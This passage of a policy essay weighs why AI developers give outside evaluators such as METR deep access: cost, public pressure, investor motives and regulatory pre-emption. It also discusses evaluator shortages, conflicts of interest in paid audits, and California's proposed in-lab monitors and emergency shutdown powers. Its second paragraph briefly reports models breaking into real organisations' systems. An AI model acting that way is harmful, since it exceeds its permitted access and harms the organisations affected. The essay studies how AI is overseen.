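Deep access costs less for a company that already has secure offices, spare staff and systems that control who can see what. Wealth and good security could help explain why the largest laboratories grant the most access, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because Google has far more money than Anthropic and has granted less documented access. One test would be for a foundation to offer a smaller developer secure equipment and a team of evaluators free of charge. A developer that had held back only because of the expense would accept, while one with something to hide would probably find another reason to refuse.

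Public pressure could explain the timing of the autumn agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI promised embedded evaluators in September, soon after the public learned that their models had broken into real organisations' systems. Google and Meta, which had no comparable incident that summer, have announced no embedded team. Mowshowitz stresses that nobody was forcing OpenAI to sign its November agreements, but a company can feel pressure without a legal order. Still, a developer committed to safety would also have responded to the incidents, because they exposed dangers that ordinary testing had missed. Anthropic had also been giving METR access to internal documents since 2025, so the summer's events probably sped up a change that had already begun. Pressure will look like a weaker explanation if access keeps deepening through 2027 without a new scandal, and like the main one if access shrinks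 once public attention moves elsewhere.

Anthropic also had investors to think about. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 20 November that the company had gone public at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, about five weeks after it announced METR's access. The paper also quoted an open letter accusing Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public".

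An approaching share sale might make deep access weaker evidence that a developer is committed to safety. Suppose that 75 per cent of committed developers would grant deep access, and that 20 per cent of uncommitted ones normally would. An outsider who started at even odds should then be about 79 per cent confident that a developer granting it is committed. If the sale raised the share of uncommitted developers granting access to 60 per cent and didn't change the share of committed ones, that confidence should be only about 56 per cent.

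Google and Meta had been public companies for years when they gave METR access in the spring, so a planned sale cannot explain their decisions. Now that Anthropic's sale is over, a useful sign would be whether it gives a second evaluator the same terms as METR. A company that wanted only to impress investors would have little reason to take that extra risk.

Developers may also hope that voluntary evaluation will make stricter laws seem unnecessary. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that AI companies are pitching outside evaluators as a way to advance safely without slowing down. Governments were considering much stronger measures. In November, a report commissioned by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed independent monitors inside laboratories and powers to order an emergency shutdown. The state's governor-elect, Xavier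 Becerra, said that from January he would work with the legislature on the proposals.

The best evidence against this motive would be a developer supporting a law that took away its control of evaluation. The record so far is mixed. CNBC reports that Newsom signed two bills in September, one creating a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic backed both in August. OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them, too late to affect whether they passed. It had also told a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, that it supported a similar provision. But companies may favour licensed evaluators whom they can still choose and pay. The California proposals will be a harder test if they let the state send monitors that a company cannot pick or dismiss.

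### Too few evaluators to go round

A developer that wants outside evaluators may not be able to get them. CNBC reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees. Even if all of them were qualified evaluators and did nothing else, they could form at most eight teams the size of METR's team at Anthropic, and the index covers nine companies. Kevin Werbach of the University of Pennsylvania called the field "not robust enough right now".

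Funding for outside evaluators is growing quickly. Recent funding commitments to METR total about $71 million, more than five times the $13.6 million it received in 2024. Vals AI, which tests how well models do industry-specific work, grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and raised $40 million. But training people to examine a training run or red-team a monitoring system takes longer than raising the money for their salaries, and the developers compete for the same people.

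Smaller developers are likely to wait longest for outside evaluators. An evaluator funded by donations has good reason to send its few experts where a discovery would matter most, usually to the companies with the most capable models. A smaller company may also struggle to host a team. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that its safety centre had ten or more technical staff, so six visitors with constant questions could take up much of the staff's time. Even Anthropic once said that working with METR had required significant science and engineering support. American evaluators might face further obstacles at a Chinese company, since either government could object to them examining the company's most sensitive systems.

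A smaller developer could hire a commercial evaluator instead, but the evaluator would then depend on its customer for income. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report has to wonder whether its business will "dry up". The same problem arises with the leading developers. Google pays outside testers for their time, and OpenAI offers to pay all of its assessors, though some decline. Both companies say payment never depends on the results. Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly, but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

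Evaluators can depend on the company they examine even if it doesn't pay them. Dan Hendrycks, who signed the letter criticising Anthropic, said that many AI safety groups privately agreed with it but feared losing relationships or future funding if they signed. He did not name them, so nobody can check how many there were. METR acknowledged a milder form of this problem in its spring report.

Demand for outside auditors will soon grow. Under Illinois's SB 315, as the Institute summarises it, large frontier developers must hire an outside auditor every year from January 2028 and give that auditor all reasonably necessary material, unredacted. If the number of qualified auditors does not keep up, companies may buy quick and superficial audits. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes government licensing of evaluators, fears that evaluators who rely on the laboratories for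 revenue will "start rubber-stamping stuff".

Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and creating a body to audit them. They recommend the deeper AAL-2 audits only for the companies closest to the state of the art, and the lighter AAL-1 audits as the starting point for other frontier developers. This would reserve the scarcest experts for the most capable models, so a smaller developer's lighter access may reflect a sensible use of auditors' time rather than a lack of commitment.

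A smaller developer could still show that it was willing to be examined. It could publish the access it would grant, the evaluator's publication rights and a closing date for applications, much as the European Code suggests for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator. If nobody suitable applied, outsiders could attribute the lack of an evaluation to the shortage of evaluators. The offer would be easy to make, but risky for a developer with something to hide, because an evaluator might accept it.
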